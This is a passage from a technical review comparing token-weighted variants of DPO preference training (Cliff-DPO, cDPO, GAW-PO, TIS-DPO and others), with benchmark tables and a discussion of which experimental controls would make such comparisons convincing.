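| Cliff-DPO, deterministic cliffs | 69.6 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| Cliff-DPO, uncertain cliffs | 71.7 | 36.6 | 60.8 |
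| Cliff-DPO, sampled-off cliffs | 70.2 | 38.5 | 61.5 |
| Cliff-DPO, uncertain and sampled-off | 71.2 | 38.0 | 61.8 |

Using both uncertain and sampled-off cliffs, Cliff-DPO beat DPO by 1.4 to 4.4 points, although its loss covered only 1% to 3% as many token positions. A small number of tokens can provide a useful training signal. But finding them requires sampling continuations to see how often each candidate token leads to the right answer, which gives far more information than a preference pair contains.

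The weak results for deterministic cliffs have two possible explanations. Ko and colleagues think the model's preference for these tokens is too strong for training to overcome, since the tokens' probability barely changed. Alternatively, the cliffs may be noise, in which case the model had little to learn from the pairs.

On that reading, the deterministic cliffs are an accidental control, because training on them targets tokens that had no effect. The original comparison isn't quite fair, since there were fewer deterministic cliffs to train on. When the researchers cut the other two sets to the same size, training on uncertain cliffs beat training on deterministic ones by 0.5 points on the larger Llama model and 1.0 on Qwen3, but did 0.2 points worse on the smaller Llama model. Most of the original gap therefore came from the number of pairs. These sets contained fewer than 3,000 pairs,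 too few to rule out a larger benefit from choosing the right tokens. Training on single tokens at random positions would be a cleaner control.

### What the cDPO re-run adds

In the re-run, cDPO, which takes its weights from two contrasting models, averaged 2.1 to 3.2 points more than DPO and came close to the best versions of Cliff-DPO. The re-run is independent evidence that the whole cDPO procedure works on newer models. It doesn't show that the token weights cause the improvement, because cDPO trained much harder than DPO. These are the settings for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

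| Setting | DPO | cDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 4,006 | 6,062 |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 3 |
| Pairs per update | 64 | 8 |
| Updates, approximately | 63 | 2,270 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00004 |
| β | 0.1 | 1.0 |

cDPO made about 36 times as many updates, at a learning rate 40 times as high. Ko and colleagues followed the published recipe for each method, which is a reasonable way to reproduce a result but a poor way to isolate the weights. In 63 small updates, DPO had hardly moved the model from its starting score. The same weakness affects DPO's comparison with Cliff-DPO, which made about 270 updates on this model. The researchers did try Cliff-DPO's settings for DPO and report that they made it worse, but they give no results for DPO with cDPO's settings.

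The re-run also leaves out RPO, which had achieved most of cDPO's gain without any token weights in Lin and colleagues' own experiments.

These experiments could also have tested the first claim, since the researchers had cDPO's weights and a way to locate cliffs, but the paper doesn't compare the two. They published the success rates after every token for all seven models, so others can check whether a method's weights are larger where the success rate falls. Such a check should compare tokens of similar probability, because cDPO gives unlikely tokens large weights whatever their effect, and sampled-off cliffs are unlikely by definition. Large weights and these cliffs would therefore overlap somewhat even if the weights were otherwise unrelated to errors.

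### Does DPO's implicit reward favour punctuation?

SePO, TGDPO and Se-DPO use a form of DPO's implicit token reward to decide which tokens matter. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), casts doubt on that choice. According to Zhao and colleagues, it found that the implicit reward can give too much importance to tokens such as punctuation and line breaks. ADPO masks many of these tokens on the grounds that they mostly add noise.

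Zhao and colleagues reply that the problem reflects an early stage of training. They ranked tokens by the size of their implicit reward at several checkpoints and found that the ranking gradually approached the final one. But the ranking had to match the final one at the last checkpoint, whichever tokens ranked highest. A ranking can stabilise with line breaks near the top, so stability isn't evidence of accuracy. Counting punctuation marks among the highest-ranked tokens early and late in training would test the reply directly.

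They also found almost no correlation between Se-DPO's final weights and how much each token's reward varied over the last checkpoints. This suggests that the network doesn't simply give higher weights to tokens with unstable rewards. It doesn't show whether decisive tokens get higher weights, because even a line break can have a large, stable reward.

A large reward on punctuation can also be correct. A line break may begin a list that annotators like, and a full stop may end an answer before it becomes repetitive. The implicit reward is meant to include such consequences. To tell a justified reward from a spurious one, researchers could sample continuations from before and after the punctuation mark and score them with a reward model not used in training.

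### Three earlier methods on the same model

The second claim, that token weights improve the trained model, is hard to judge from separate papers, which use different models, data and judges. Dutulescu and colleagues compared methods directly by training Olmo 3 with GAW-PO, DPO and three earlier weighting methods on the same set of about 209,000 preference pairs. They then ran the eleven benchmarks from their β sweep three times with different seeds.

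GAW-PO gained most over DPO on BBH and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The table separates those two from the other nine.

| Method | Average of all eleven | BBH | LiveCodeBench | Average of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.86 | 44.40 | 20.30 | 41.53 |
| DPO | 41.02 | 45.45 | 21.36 | 42.71 |
| TIS-DPO | 41.34 | 45.33 | 21.88 | 43.06 |
| TI-DPO | 40.91 | 45.13 | 21.24 | 42.63 |
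| AAO | 40.52 | 44.87 | 20.92 | 42.22 |
| GAW-PO | 41.99 | 49.81 | 24.78 | 43.04 |

Two of the three earlier methods, TI-DPO and AAO, did no better than DPO, although AAO had led in every comparison in its own paper. The third, TIS-DPO, gained 0.3 points, about one and a half times the standard error of the difference if the benchmarks vary independently.

GAW-PO's 0.97-point lead over DPO is too large to be easily explained by evaluation noise, but nearly three quarters of the summed gain comes from BBH and LiveCodeBench. On the other nine benchmarks, GAW-PO and TIS-DPO scored almost the same. GAW-PO scored lower than DPO on three benchmarks, and its largest loss was 3.5 points on GPQA, which tests graduate-level science.

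The model before preference training was never retrained, yet its scores vary about as much across the three runs as DPO's do. The three seeds may therefore apply only to the evaluation. If so, the published spread leaves out variation between training runs.

### Is the test fair to the earlier methods?

Dutulescu and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, mostly with the settings recommended in the original papers, and didn't search for the best settings on Olmo 3. GAW-PO's learning rate was five times the rate for TIS-DPO and AAO and twice the rate for TI-DPO, which weakens these comparisons, as its higher rate does the one with DPO. Since GAW-PO and DPO scored about the same at β = 0.1 when their rates were equal, the learning rate may explain much of GAW-PO's lead.

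Some of the earlier methods also ran in a reduced form. TI-DPO ran without its triplet loss, which had added 2.4 points in TI-DPO's own ablation, and AAO used fixed thresholds instead of learning them. The TIS-DPO run rescaled the weights in each response, which the original version does not do. Rescaling makes the run a better test of how the weight is distributed, but removes any benefit from changing a response's total weight.

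The tasks also differ. TIS-DPO's largest gains were in making answers safer, while AAO's were on chat benchmarks. The eleven benchmarks include neither kind of test. The results therefore suggest that the gains don't carry over easily to technical tasks, but they don't contradict the original findings.

The methods also had little room to differ at β = 0.1, because DPO improved the starting model by only 1.2 points. At β = 0.002, GAW-PO's uniform-weight control averaged 3.7 points more than the best result in the table without trying to pick out important tokens. In these experiments, β and the overall strength of the penalty mattered more than the weighting method.

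### Which controls would make a test convincing?

A test must rule out several simpler explanations to show that better credit assignment improves a model. Five controls would cover the most common explanations. The table lists papers that ran each control at least in part, identified by their methods.

| Control | Explanation it rules out | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights with the same total | Pushing whole responses more or less hard is enough | OTPO and GAW-PO; TI-DPO, with an unclear total |
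| The method's own weights, shuffled within each response | Any uneven weights would work | Partly in TIS-DPO, AAO, TI-DPO and GAW-PO, with random weights, and in ConfPO, with random selection |
| A tuned β and learning rate for DPO | The baseline had poor settings | D2PO, with two values of β; GAW-PO, with seven values of β but one learning rate |
| Length-controlled judging | Judges preferred longer answers | SePO, ConfPO, Se-DPO, OTPO, AAO, AttentionPO, D2PO, ADPO and 2D-DPO |
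| Several training seeds | One run was lucky | Cliff-DPO, with three; possibly GAW-PO |

Huang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both keep DPO's total weight, so ordinary DPO is the correct control for the total. This control is valid only if the DPO run and the token-weighted run use the same β, learning rate, software and data, but neither paper seems to have trained its own DPO model for the main comparison.

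Random weights are a weaker control than shuffled ones, because they can also change the total and spread of the weights in each response. TIS-DPO's random weights, for example, did so badly that something other than poor token choice may have gone wrong. TGDPO's test with rewards from a weaker model may have changed too little, because those rewards could still have favoured the same tokens.

β and the learning rate need tuning together, because both affect how far the policy moves from its starting point. A fair search gives DPO as many trials as the new method, and picks the settings on data that play no part in the final scores.

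Length-controlled judging is the easiest control to add and the most common in these papers. Tests with checkable answers, such as those used for cDPO and GAW-PO, avoid the judge's preference for long answers altogether. But they can't show whether people would like the model's style, so a method meant for general use needs both kinds of test.

The cDPO re-run shows why training seeds matter. On MATH500, the standard error over three training runs of the larger Llama model was 1.4 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points between single runs. Many published gains from token weighting are smaller than that and appear to come from one run per method. Scores on chat benchmarks may vary less or more between runs, but a confidence interval based on the number of test questions doesn't measure that variation.

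These controls are feasible for methods that compute their weights before training. For GAW-PO, training on three seeds with each of the original, uniform and shuffled weights would take nine runs of about 40 GPU-hours each, or about 360 GPU-hours in total. Its sweep over seven values of β took about as much compute.
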